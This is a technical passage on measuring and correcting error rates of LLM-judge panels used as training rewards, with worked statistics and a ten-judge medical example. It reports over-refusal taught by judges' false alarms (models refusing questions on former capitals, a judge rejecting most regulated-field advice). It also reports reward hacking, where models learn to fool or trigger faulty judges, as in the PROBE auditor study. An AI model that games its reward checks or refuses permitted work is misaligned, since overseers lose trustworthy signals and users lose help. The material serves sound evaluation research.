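Some judges return only a pass or fail, or a rating from 1 to 10, so their curve is a few separate points. Provost and Fawcett draw the tightest outward-bulging line around these points, called the convex hull. A setting below that line is never the best choice, no matter how harmful each kind of error is.

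Developers often choose the cut-off that maximises Youden's index instead, which is always the point where the slope of the ROC curve is 1. *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* (Smits, 2010) shows that this choice implies a cost ratio that changes with how common the condition is. At a prevalence of 25%, a miss counts as much as three false alarms, and at 75% the ratio is reversed. If 1% of responses have a wrong dose, one miss counts as much as 99 false alarms. The method also ignores how one judge's false alarms affect the other constraints.

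The slope rule requires an estimate of π_j, which a developer can get without labelling thousands of responses. If a judge flags a share q of the model's answers, the share that break the constraint is

$$\pi=\frac{q-\alpha}{1-\alpha-\beta}$$

Epidemiologists use this Rogan–Gladen estimate to find how common a disease is, and Böttcher and colleagues extend it to several tests. If a judge with α = 5% and β = 20% flags 8% of answers, the estimated violation rate is 4%. But the estimate is sensitive to errors in α. If the true α is 6%, the estimated rate falls to 2.7%.

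*Noisy but Valid* (2026) measures the judge's error rates on a small human-labelled set and accounts for the uncertainty in those rates in the final test. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the violation rate and both error rates together, using the human labels to limit how far the error-rate estimates can move. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%. Estimating separate rates for responses grouped by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30%, with the largest gains when labels were scarce.

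### Building the test sets

The developer needs three kinds of labelled responses: fully compliant answers, answers with exactly one violation, and refusals.

The compliant answers should come from the model about to be trained, since a judge may handle another model's style differently. They should satisfy every constraint, so one set can test all the judges. They should also cover many sensitive but harmless topics, because false alarms are most likely to teach refusal when they are concentrated on a topic, as Yue and Vance found with former capitals.

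*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) gives an example close to the paracetamol panel. Six judges assessed answers to 300 questions that mostly asked for advice in regulated fields such as finance. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most of the answers unsafe, explaining that a language model shouldn't give such advice at all. The other judges were much more lenient. A training reward based on Haiku's standard would penalize nearly every useful answer in these fields.

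A random sample can easily miss a narrow trigger. Testing a few answers on each of many topics will find it with fewer answers in total than testing many answers on a few topics. If a judge fails half of the good answers on a topic, it has a 97% chance of failing at least one of five. If it fails only 0.5% of good answers, it will still fail at least one of five on about 2.5% of topics by chance, and the developer can test more answers on those topics.

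Vishnubhotla and colleagues also translated the answers into five languages and rewrote them in ten styles, for example more formally or with the verdict last. All six judges were inconsistent on some criteria. Consistency alone doesn't show that a judge is reliable, however. GPT-4o-mini gave the same safety verdict on every advice answer in all six languages, but so would a judge that passes everything. Test sets therefore also need answers that violate the criteria.

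A developer can measure β with answers that each break only one constraint. If an answer breaks two, another judge may reject it, which hides the first judge's miss. The developer can make single-violation answers by inserting one fault into a compliant answer, but should add some of the model's own violations, which may be subtler. The test set should include both needless and warranted refusals, because a helpfulness judge has to tell them apart.

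Each response needs a separate label for every constraint. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) describes a benchmark with human verdicts on individual criteria. It scores judges by balanced accuracy, the average of the two pass-or-fail accuracies, which equals (1 + J)/2. Gupta and Joshi report that 18 judges scored from 56% to 85% on the harder half of a set of disputed criteria, so J ranged from about 0.11 to 0.70. Balanced accuracy can't be used to set a false-alarm limit, because a judge with α = 1% and β = 29% gets the same score as one with α = 29% and β = 1%.

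Cut-offs should be checked on different answers from those used to choose them. *FEND* (2026), a paper on detecting machine voices on phone calls, split its recordings by call so that no call appeared in both sets. On the set used for checking, the false-positive rates were within a percentage point of the targets. For a training reward, the split should be by prompt.

### How many answers to label

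If a judge's true false-alarm rate is α, the chance that it raises no alarm on n compliant answers is (1 − α)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is below α, this chance has to be at most 5%, which requires

$$n\ge\frac{\log 0.05}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

*Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) gives the same formula for choosing cut-offs. The formula requires 59 answers for a rate of 5% and 598 for 0.5%. If no judge raises an alarm on about 60 compliant answers, that supports an upper limit of 5% on the whole panel's false-alarm rate. Showing that one judge's rate is below 0.5% takes about 600 answers, but the same 600 can test all ten judges.

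These are minimum numbers, and a good panel can easily fail such a short test. If the true combined rate is 1%, the panel has a 45% chance of raising at least one alarm in 59 answers. With a larger sample, a panel can raise some alarms and still pass.

| Alarms observed | Answers needed for a 5% limit | Answers needed for a 0.5% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 598 |
| 1 | 93 | about 950 |
| 2 | 124 | about 1,260 |
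| 5 | 208 | about 2,100 |
| 10 | 336 | about 3,390 |

Three alarms in 600 answers is an observed rate of 0.5%, but the true rate could be as high as 1.3%. For this reason, *FEND* reports no results for a 0.5% limit. Its test set had 1,324 human recordings, so the limit would have allowed about six false positives, and the uncertainty would have been larger than the differences between the settings being compared.

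The same uncertainty affects the choice of cut-off. If the cut-off is lowered until the judge fails exactly the permitted share of compliant answers in a sample, the true failure rate for compliant answers can still exceed the limit. This happened in about half of the 1,000 simulations that Tong and colleagues ran with a limit of 5%. They instead sort the scores of the compliant answers and choose a cut-off high enough to keep the risk of exceeding the limit small. With 2,000 compliant answers, a limit of 0.5% and a 5% risk of exceeding it, the judge may fail only 4 answers, rather than the 10 that make up 0.5% of the sample.

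The calculations assume that the answers are independent. Eight answers to the same prompt provide less information than one answer to each of eight prompts, so one answer per prompt is best.

Measuring the panel directly takes much less work than proving that each judge stays within its share of the allowed errors, and it includes the effect of overlapping errors. The developer should also record, for each failed answer, whether only one judge failed it. If the privacy judge was the only one to fail 58 compliant answers, removing it would restore the reward to exactly those 58. The total number of answers it failed would overstate the benefit, because other judges failed some of them too.

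### When the labels are wrong

When the limit on false alarms is 0.5%, mistakes in the labels can outnumber the judge's real false alarms. Suppose 1% of the answers labelled compliant actually break the constraint and the judge catches 80% of them. The judge will appear to have a false-alarm rate of at least 0.8%, even if it never makes a false alarm.

A developer who trusts those labels will raise the cut-off too far. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (Yao, Rava and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which 15% of the cases in the protected class (here, compliant answers) have the wrong label. A cut-off that seems to fail 5% of compliant answers actually fails 0.6% and misses 70% of violations. With correct labels, the cut-off for 5% would miss 36% of violations. The paper gives a correction that allows a lower cut-off, but it needs a figure for the label errors that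 is certain not to be too high, which an ordinary estimate can't guarantee.

Labels from a strong model don't solve the problem. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used GPT-4o's verdicts as its reference, and a human check of 600 of them found 90.9% agreement. The 9.1% disagreement rate is about 18 times the limit for one judge.

The practical remedy is to have people reread every compliant answer that a judge failed. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (2026), a study of models that check mathematical steps, sorts such cases into four groups: the judge was wrong, its objection was defensible, the case was unclear, or the original label was wrong. One author did all the sorting, so there is no measure of how often two people would agree. When the judge is used for a reward, reviewers should also see some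 answers that it passed, without knowing which are which. Otherwise they may assume that every answer they see has a fault.

When a reviewer has a defensible objection to a judge's verdict, the rule usually needs rewriting. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), a human reviewer disagreed with automated judges in three of 30 cases. In each, an AI agent had edited a file while answering a question, but changed only comments or documents. The reviewer considered these edits unimportant, but the written rule covered all edits, so the paper counted the judges' verdicts as correct. A developer who shared the reviewer's view would have to count the three verdicts as false alarms and change the rule.

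### If the panel can't meet the limit

Rewriting the constraint is usually the best repair, because clearer text can reduce both false alarms and misses, as it did in Beno's tests. In *PReMISE*, Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) check whether each criterion covers a single behaviour, has consistent conditions, can be judged from the response, is concrete enough to apply, and has clear limits. They then show a language model examples of the judge's correct and incorrect verdicts and ask it to revise the criterion, for example by stating when the criterion applies or splitting it in two.

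They accept a revision only if it improves results on separate data. They wanted to stop bad responses from earning high scores, and the success rate of responses written to exploit the criteria fell from 46.4% to 36.0%. Agreement between judges hardly changed. To reduce false alarms, a developer can use the same procedure but accept a revision only if it lowers α without raising β beyond a set amount.

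The developer can also merge judges. Combining ten constraints into five verdicts doubles each judge's share of the limit, from 0.5% to 1%, but the developer has to measure the merged judges again because their error rates can't be calculated from the old ones. Dropping a judge makes sense when the violations it alone catches matter less than the good answers it alone fails.

If a judge catches many violations but also raises many false alarms, a second judge can confirm the violations it reports. The developer can also let only the most serious constraints veto a response. With four vetoes instead of ten, each judge's share of the limit rises to 1.25%, and the other six constraints can contribute to an average.

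### How rewording a rule changes the verdicts

Rewording a judge's rule effectively creates a new judge, even if the meaning stays the same. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* tested this on records of AI agents at work. Three people certified that each rewording kept the original meaning. The judges were also run several times on the identical prompt, at the setting that should give the least variation. The table's two middle columns show the percentage of verdicts that changed beyond the level seen in those reruns.

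| Judge | Verdicts that differed between identical runs | Extra changes, all equivalent rewordings | Extra changes, exceptions moved to the front | Changes from a strict to a lenient rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 6.4% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 9.1% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 6.6% | 35.0% |
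| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

Moving the exceptions changed as many as 9.1% of verdicts, about 18 times a 0.5% limit. GPT-5.6-sol, the most capable of the five judges, wasn't affected by equivalent rewordings, but its verdicts still varied between identical runs. The test deliberately included many ambiguous cases, so ordinary responses would probably produce fewer changes. Even on clear cases, the four smaller judges changed 2.7% to 6.5% of their verdicts, on top of the changes between identical runs.

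The last column compares wording such as "any violation" with "clear and significant violations". The softer wording changed between a third and two thirds of the verdicts, nearly all from unsafe to safe, so it can reduce false alarms in judges that return no score. The adjustment is crude because it changes so many verdicts, and the developer would have to measure how many more violations the judge misses.

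Adding a version number or a reviewer's note to the policy, without changing the rule itself, also changed 2.5–10.5% of verdicts, mostly towards unsafe. Gemini returned malformed output for about a fifth of the equivalent rewordings. If the training code treats unreadable verdicts as fails, each malformed output could be a false alarm. Developers should therefore finalize the entire prompt before measuring error rates and decide how to handle unreadable verdicts.

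Developers also have to run the tests with their own policy. GPT-5.4-mini was the least sensitive of the four smaller judges to rewording under one policy and the most sensitive under another.

A new version of the judge also requires new measurements. When a new version of Jev came out, Lee and colleagues rescored all 4,324 of their test items for 14 US cents. The two versions agreed on 98.2–99.3% of items, depending on the dataset. Even 0.7% disagreement could use up one judge's entire limit, but the new version raised no confident false alarms on the main test set. They kept the old confidence threshold of 0.93 because it still met their accuracy target. Choosing a new threshold from their 100 calibration items would have lowered it to 0.86 because of only one or two items.

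### A panel of ten, from counts to cut-offs

This example uses invented counts for the ten judges of medical answers. The developer gives a refusal a reward of 0.5 and sets A at 5%. The first test set has 2,000 compliant answers, each to a different prompt, and, for each constraint, 200 answers that violate only that constraint. To be 95% confident that the panel's true rate of failing compliant answers is below 5%, the developer can accept at most 83 failures among the 2,000.

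At the usual cut-off of 0.5, the judges raise 345 false alarms on 290 compliant answers, a combined rate of 14.5%. The privacy judge raises 70 of these alarms, including 42 on the 50 answers that mention a relative's illness. Raising its cut-off to 0.95 removes only one of the 42. The developer therefore rewrites the rule to say that repeating health details the user supplied is not a breach, and checks the new text on answers to other prompts.

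The table shows the counts with the new privacy rule. Each pair gives the false alarms among 2,000 compliant answers, then the misses among 200 violations. "Share × harm" is the percentage of the model's answers that break the constraint, multiplied by the harm of rewarding one such answer. The harm scale counts a mild product promotion as 1.

| Constraint | Share × harm | Cut-off 0.95 | Cut-off 0.8 | Cut-off 0.5 | Value of moving from 0.95 to 0.8 |
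|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dosage errors | 4% × 20 | 6 / 70 | 18 / 44 | 40 / 30 | 17.3 |
| Missed drug interactions | 5% × 10 | 8 / 90 | 24 / 60 | 60 / 40 | 9.4 |
| Missing overdose warnings | 10% × 3 | 4 / 50 | 10 / 32 | 24 / 20 | 9.0 |
| Advice to stop a medicine | 1% × 20 | 2 / 40 | 6 / 26 | 16 / 18 | 7.0 |
| Invented sources | 5% × 3 | 10 / 80 | 26 / 56 | 64 / 36 | 2.3 |
| Privacy breaches | 1% × 10 | 3 / 48 | 9 / 36 | 22 / 26 | 2.0 |
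| Unfounded diagnoses | 4% × 2 | 6 / 70 | 16 / 48 | 40 / 30 | 1.8 |
| Contempt for the user | 0.5% × 4 | 1 / 30 | 4 / 22 | 10 / 14 | 0.5 |
| Product promotion | 1% × 1 | 2 / 40 | 6 / 28 | 20 / 18 | 0.3 |
| Wrong language (a program) | 2% × 1 | 1 / 2 | 1 / 2 | 1 / 2 | – |
| Total false alarms | | 43 | 120 | 297 | |

A cut-off of 0.8 for every judge would produce too many alarms. A cut-off of 0.95 for every judge produces only 43, which leaves room for 40 more where they prevent the most harm. Lowering the dosage judge's cut-off from 0.95 to 0.8 catches another 26 of 200 violations (13%) and fails another 12 of 2,000 compliant answers (0.6%). The slope is 13/0.6, or 21.7, and multiplying it by 4% × 20 gives a value of 17.3.

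The developer makes the most valuable moves first. Lowering the cut-off to 0.8 for the first four judges in the table adds 38 alarms, for a total of 81. The next best move, lowering the dosage judge's cut-off to 0.5, has a value of 5.1 but would add 22 more alarms. Compared with a cut-off of 0.95 for every judge, the first four moves reduce the expected harm from misses by about 30%.

The 5% limit also implies how bad each kind of error is relative to the others. The developer accepted moves worth 7.0 or more and rejected one worth 5.1. If about 70% of the model's answers satisfy every constraint, these choices amount to treating a false alarm as 7 to 10 times as bad as rewarding a mild promotion. Rewarding a wrong dose is then only two to three times as bad as failing a good answer. A developer who thinks that ratio is too low should raise A or find a better dosage judge.

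At a cut-off of 0.8, the interactions judge still misses 30% of violations, so the developer returns the cut-off to 0.5 and adds a second judge to check the failures it reports. The second judge clears 45 of the 60 false alarms but also wrongly clears 10 of the 160 violations the first judge caught. This leaves 15 false alarms and 50 missed violations, fewer of each than the 24 and 60 at 0.8.

| Constraint | Final cut-off | False-alarm rate | Miss rate |
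|---|---|---|---|
| Dosage errors | 0.8 | 0.9% | 22% |
| Missed drug interactions | 0.5, confirmed | 0.75% | 25% |
| Missing overdose warnings | 0.8 | 0.5% | 16% |
| Advice to stop a medicine | 0.8 | 0.3% | 13% |
| Invented sources | 0.95 | 0.5% | 40% |
| Privacy breaches | 0.95 | 0.15% | 24% |
| Unfounded diagnoses | 0.95 | 0.3% | 35% |
| Contempt for the user | 0.95 | 0.05% | 15% |
| Product promotion | 0.95 | 0.1% | 20% |
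| Wrong language | – | 0.05% | 1% |

The false-alarm rates add up to 3.6%. This total is probably slightly too low, because the developer chose the cut-offs using these same answers. The final check therefore uses 1,000 new compliant answers and allows the panel to fail at most 38. The panel fails 31, so the developer can be 95% confident that the combined rate is below about 4.2%.

The panel still passes two in five of the answers that cite invented sources. Lowering that judge's cut-off to 0.8 would use up 16 more alarms, but only 11 of the original 83 remain. Writing a program that looks up each cited source would probably be a better use of the developer's time.

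## Detecting and correcting the distortion during training

In the worked example, the panel failed 31 of 1,000 compliant answers written by the untrained model. Each update changes how the model writes, so even an unchanged judge can start making more errors, or different ones. A developer therefore has to keep measuring the error rates during training. The developer can also adjust the reward for the measured rates, but this helps in fewer cases than one might expect from the formula.

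### Why measured rates go stale

A judge's errors can depend on how hard the prompt is. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models solve 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, then judge one another's solutions without seeing the right answers. They ranked the problems by how often the models solved them, divided them into quarters, and examined GPT-4o's verdicts on 5,000 correct solutions from each quarter. GPT-4o wrongly rejected 49.0% of the correct solutions in the hardest quarter and 0.6% in the easiest, which are the rates Gupta and Joshi cite.

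GPT-4o often solved the problem itself and compared the results, so a mistake in its solution could make it reject a correct answer. On hard problems, 39.1% of its wrong rejections contained such a mistake. A dosage judge that has to work out the safe dose has the same weakness, but a program that checks a reply's language doesn't.

As a model improves, a larger share of its correct answers are to hard prompts, which raises the average false-alarm rate. Suppose half the prompts are like the easiest quarter and half are like the hardest. A model that correctly answers 90% of the easy prompts and 5% of the hard ones loses the reward for 3% of its correct answers. If training raises those figures to 95% and 50%, the model loses the reward for 17% of its correct answers.

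Misses can increase too. In mathematics, the judge Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues found that weaker models more often contradict themselves or make basic errors, which are easy to spot. But these results compare different models, not one model at different stages of training.

There is less evidence from training itself, and most of it concerns misses. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that used a weak judge to train on medical rubrics. Among the criteria that the judge began to credit during training, the proportion credited wrongly rose from 39% to 65%. A strong judge showed no such trend. Another study used a model's own majority answer as the answer key, and reward accuracy fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps while the average reward kept rising. Gupta and Joshi call drift a hypothesis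 for judges that compare a response with a trusted reference answer.

### What to check, and how often

| Check | What it reveals | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate on a fixed set of known good answers | A change in the judges, such as a new model version or more unreadable verdicts | Errors on kinds of answer that the set doesn't contain |
| Refusals of harmless prompts, by topic | Topics on which the model has learned to refuse | Evasive replies that don't look like refusals |
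| The model's answers when refusal is blocked | Whether it can still answer | Why it started refusing |
| Failures caused by one judge alone | Which judge's verdicts decide the reward | Topics the model already avoids |
| Human review of a sample of failed answers | How many of the failures are false alarms | Misses, unless people also review passed answers |

The fixed set can't show drift caused by the model, because the answers in the set never change. To detect that drift, the developer needs fresh answers from the current model. If the pass rate on compliant fresh answers falls while the rate on the fixed set holds steady, the model is now producing kinds of answers that the judges grade less accurately.

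Refusals need to be counted by topic because a failure confined to one topic barely changes the overall rate. If a topic makes up 1% of prompts and its refusal rate jumps from 5% to 90%, the overall rate rises by only 0.85 percentage points. Yue and Vance's models looked normal overall while refusing nearly every question about former capitals. Average accuracy can also hide losses. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments with self-graded rewards in which models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and gained it for only 0.7%, although first-attempt accuracy stayed flat or rose.

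Blocking the model's refusals helps the developer choose a remedy. If the model then answers well, as Yue and Vance's model did on questions about former capitals, its knowledge is intact and the developer can repair the judge and continue training. If it answers badly, going back to an earlier checkpoint is safer. Blocking one phrase works when the model always says "I don't know". If its refusals vary, the developer can supply the first words of an answer and let the model continue.

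A fall in one judge's lone failures is harder to interpret than a rise. The model may have stopped breaking the rule, or it may have stopped writing about whatever triggered the failures. For the privacy judge, the developer should also count how often replies mention a relative's illness on prompts where the illness is relevant. If both numbers fall, the model is probably avoiding the subject.

Human review also gives an up-to-date estimate of the false-alarm rate. Let q be the share of the model's answers that the panel passes, w the share of failed answers that reviewers find compliant, and g the share of passed answers that they find compliant. Then

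$$\hat\alpha=\frac{(1-q)\,w}{(1-q)\,w+q\,g}$$

If the panel passes 70% of answers, and reviewers find that 40% of the failed answers and 95% of the passed ones comply, then the panel fails an estimated 15% of compliant answers (0.12/0.785). If the 40% figure comes from a sample of 100 failed answers, sampling error alone means the rate could be between about 12% and 18%.

Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training. That isn't often enough for a developer who wants to intervene. In one study they cite, models that found a way to fool the judge settled into doing so within about 170 steps, and Yue and Vance's runs lasted 120 updates. Checking every few dozen updates would leave time to act.

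### Flags that no program could confirm

In *PROBE* (October 2026), Mishra, Sharma and colleagues found that a judge's false alarms increased during training. They trained a small model, the auditor, to play customers of a flight-booking agent and lead it into breaking any of 20 rules. The agent didn't change. Programs checked 16 of the rules, and a language-model judge helped score the other four, including one that required the customer's explicit confirmation before any change to a booking.

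Two of the researchers labelled 208 verdicts on those four rules and disagreed on one. On the remaining 207, the judge flagged 159 violations (77%) and the humans 42 (20%). The judge raised 121 false alarms on 165 compliant cases and missed 4 of the 42 violations, so α was 73%, β was 10% and Youden's index was only 0.17. Before the human study, the team had checked the judge only for consistency, and repeated calls had agreed on more than 90% of labels.

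During GRPO training of the auditor, flagged violations of the confirmation rule rose from 133 to 302 between checkpoints. A program that searched the records for booking changes without prior confirmation found none. The agent had little opportunity to break the rule, since in the final evaluation with this auditor it made 461 searches but held or booked flights only nine times. An auditor trained with DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse attempts, showed no such rise.

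The auditor earned reward for every flag, so it learned to produce conversations that the judge would flag. A constraint panel rewards passes, so a model trained on it would learn to avoid whatever triggers a flag. The number of flags would fall, which would look like better compliance. In either case, the developer needs a check that doesn't feed into the reward.

The distortion was hard to see in the overall result. When Mishra and colleagues replaced the judge with programs for all 20 rules, the share of rules that their best auditors got the agent to break fell only from 60% to 55%, and the ranking of methods stayed the same. The program can miss violations that depend on meaning, but for this rule the human labels agreed with it, since none of the judge's flags in the labelled sample was correct. The paper suggests using a better judge or correcting the reward with the measured error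 rates.

### Deriving the corrected reward

Let t be 1 if a response complies and 0 if it doesn't, and let v be the panel's verdict, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. A compliant response passes with probability 1 − α and a violating one with probability β, so the average verdict is

$$E[v\mid t]=\beta+J\,t$$

Solving for t gives a corrected reward whose average is exactly 1 for compliant responses and 0 for violating ones:

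$$\hat r=\frac{v-\beta}{J}$$

El Mansouri and colleagues adapted this correction from research on learning with mislabelled data. For the panel of ten judges at α = 5% and β = 20%, the combined false-alarm rate is 40.1%, the miss rate for a single violation is 12.6% and J is 0.47. A pass is then worth (1 − 0.126)/0.47, or 1.85, and a fail is worth −0.27. A compliant response averages 0.599 × 1.85 − 0.401 × 0.27, which is 1.

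The price is a higher variance:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat r\mid t=1)=\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{J^2},\qquad \operatorname{Var}(\hat r\mid t=0)=\frac{\beta(1-\beta)}{J^2}$$

For this panel, the correction raises the standard deviation of the reward from 0.49 to 1.04 for compliant responses and from 0.33 to 0.70 for violating ones. The gap between their average rewards grows by the same factor, 2.1, so the two kinds of response are no easier to tell apart. The correction fixes the average reward but adds no information about which failures were false alarms.

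In practice, the formula also requires J to be above zero. It is undefined when J is zero, and a negative J makes it reverse every verdict, which is safe only if the developer is certain of J's sign. Rad and colleagues therefore advise measuring J early.

### Why GRPO cancels a constant correction

If the error rates are the same for every response in a group, the correction has the form av + b, where a is 1/J and b is −β/J. It changes the group's average from μ to aμ + b and its standard deviation from σ to aσ. The advantage is therefore

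$$\frac{(av+b)-(a\mu+b)}{a\sigma}=\frac{v-\mu}{\sigma}$$

In a group of eight with two passes, the advantages are +1.73 and −0.58 with or without the correction.

El Mansouri and colleagues prove this and propose changing the divisor as well. They take the variance of the corrected rewards, subtract the part due to the judge's errors, and divide by the square root of what remains. This changes how much each prompt counts in the update, but every failed response in a group still gets the same advantage. The table shows their results for Qwen3-0.6B on GSM8K.

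| Source of verdicts | Uncorrected | Corrected reward, usual divisor | Corrected reward and divisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| True verdicts with random errors (α = 10%, β = 20%) | 75.7% | 75.4% | 77.9% |
| Reward model based on Llama3.1-8B | 76.5% | 72.8% | 79.1% |
| Reward model AceMath-7B | 72.4% | 73.1% | 75.2% |

The first two columns should be equal because the advantages are identical. The gaps between them more likely come from chance or some other difference between the runs, though El Mansouri and colleagues read them as evidence that both parts of the correction are necessary. The 3.7-point gap in the second row is larger than any of the gains from the full correction, so those gains are uncertain.

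The new divisor is also unreliable when the panel is very noisy. With ten judges at the usual rates, a group of eight with six passes gives a negative variance estimate. The algorithm then substitutes a small positive number, and dividing by it can make the update from that group very large.

The correction does have an effect in Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation. With the two reward models, it raised accuracy on GSM8K by 2.3 to 6.7 percentage points. The largest gain was for Llama-3.2-1B with AceMath-7B, from 52.5% to 59.2%. On programming problems, the gains were 0.1 and 1.5 points.

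These gains may come from larger reward updates rather than from removing bias. With one J for the whole training set, the correction multiplies every reward update by 1/J, which also makes the KL penalty relatively weaker. A developer could get the same update by multiplying the learning rate by 1/J and the KL weight by J. In one test with artificial errors, Llama-3.2-1B reached 71.0% with the correction, compared with 65.7% when trained on perfect verdicts, which suggests that the original learning rate was too low or the KL weight too high.

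### When error rates differ within a group

A correction can change the ranking within a group if it uses different error rates for different kinds of response. Suppose a privacy judge fails 40% of good answers that mention a relative's illness and 2% of other good answers, and misses 20% of privacy breaches in both kinds of response. Without a correction, good answers average a reward of 0.60 if they mention the illness and 0.98 if they don't, so training favours leaving the illness out. With separate corrections, a pass scores 2.00 for answers that mention the illness and 1.03 for those that don't, and both kinds of good answer average 1.

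The same approach can offset the advantage of refusing. The ten-judge panel passes 60% of good answers and 95% of refusals. With the corrected rewards of 1.85 for passing and −0.27 for failing, good answers average 1. Refusals also average 1 if they earn 1/0.95, or about 1.05, for passing and 0 for failing. In a group of seven good answers and one refusal, this lowers the refusal's average advantage from +0.66 to about −0.07. Because the two averages are equal, the panel still needs a helpfulness judge to favour answering.

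Separate corrections require the developer to know what makes the judge fail good answers and to measure α and β for each kind of response. They also become very noisy where the judge is poor. If the judge fails 84% of good answers that mention an illness and misses 5% of breaches, J is 0.11 and the corrected reward for a pass is 8.6. A small error in the estimated rates could then lead to large rewards for breaches. If the judge fails every such answer, there are no passes to scale up, and only a better judge will help.

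### Estimating the rates as training proceeds

El Mansouri and colleagues measured the error rates once, before training, on about 1,500 problems. They made half of the answers wrong by altering numbers, and such errors may be easier to catch than the model's own. They also used one pair of rates for all prompts, so their correction can't account for error rates that change during training or differ between topics.

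Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, keep the estimate of α current with an appeal mechanism, in which a small language model rechecks answers that a rule-based checker rejected. Gupta and Joshi report that the model rechecks about 10% of the rejections.

The "forward" correction, one of two that Cai and colleagues derive, needs only α. If a pass counts as α and a fail as −(1 − α), compliant responses average 0 and violating ones average −J, so the update points the right way whatever β is. These weights equal v − (1 − α), and subtracting a group's average would cancel the constant (1 − α). Gupta and Joshi note that the corrections therefore have to come after group normalisation.

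When the checker's false alarms depended on the format of the answer, the forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real checkers, the gains over the uncorrected reward were only 1.2 to 2.8 points. Gupta and Joshi also cite a test in which the wrong labels followed the model's own mistakes, and the forward correction failed even with the true error rates. Nobody has tested either correction on misses that the model can learn to trigger.

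Changing individual verdicts can do more than rescaling them. If the second model rechecks every failure instead of a tenth of them, it can restore the reward to the particular answers that wrongly lost it. Training can also use a slower, more accurate judge for some of the updates. According to Gupta and Joshi, Egashira and colleagues tried this with a perfect checker. When they used it every ten steps, training that would have plateaued was only delayed. Preventing a collapse required using it every second step, and even then the model kept producing the text that fooled the faulty checker.
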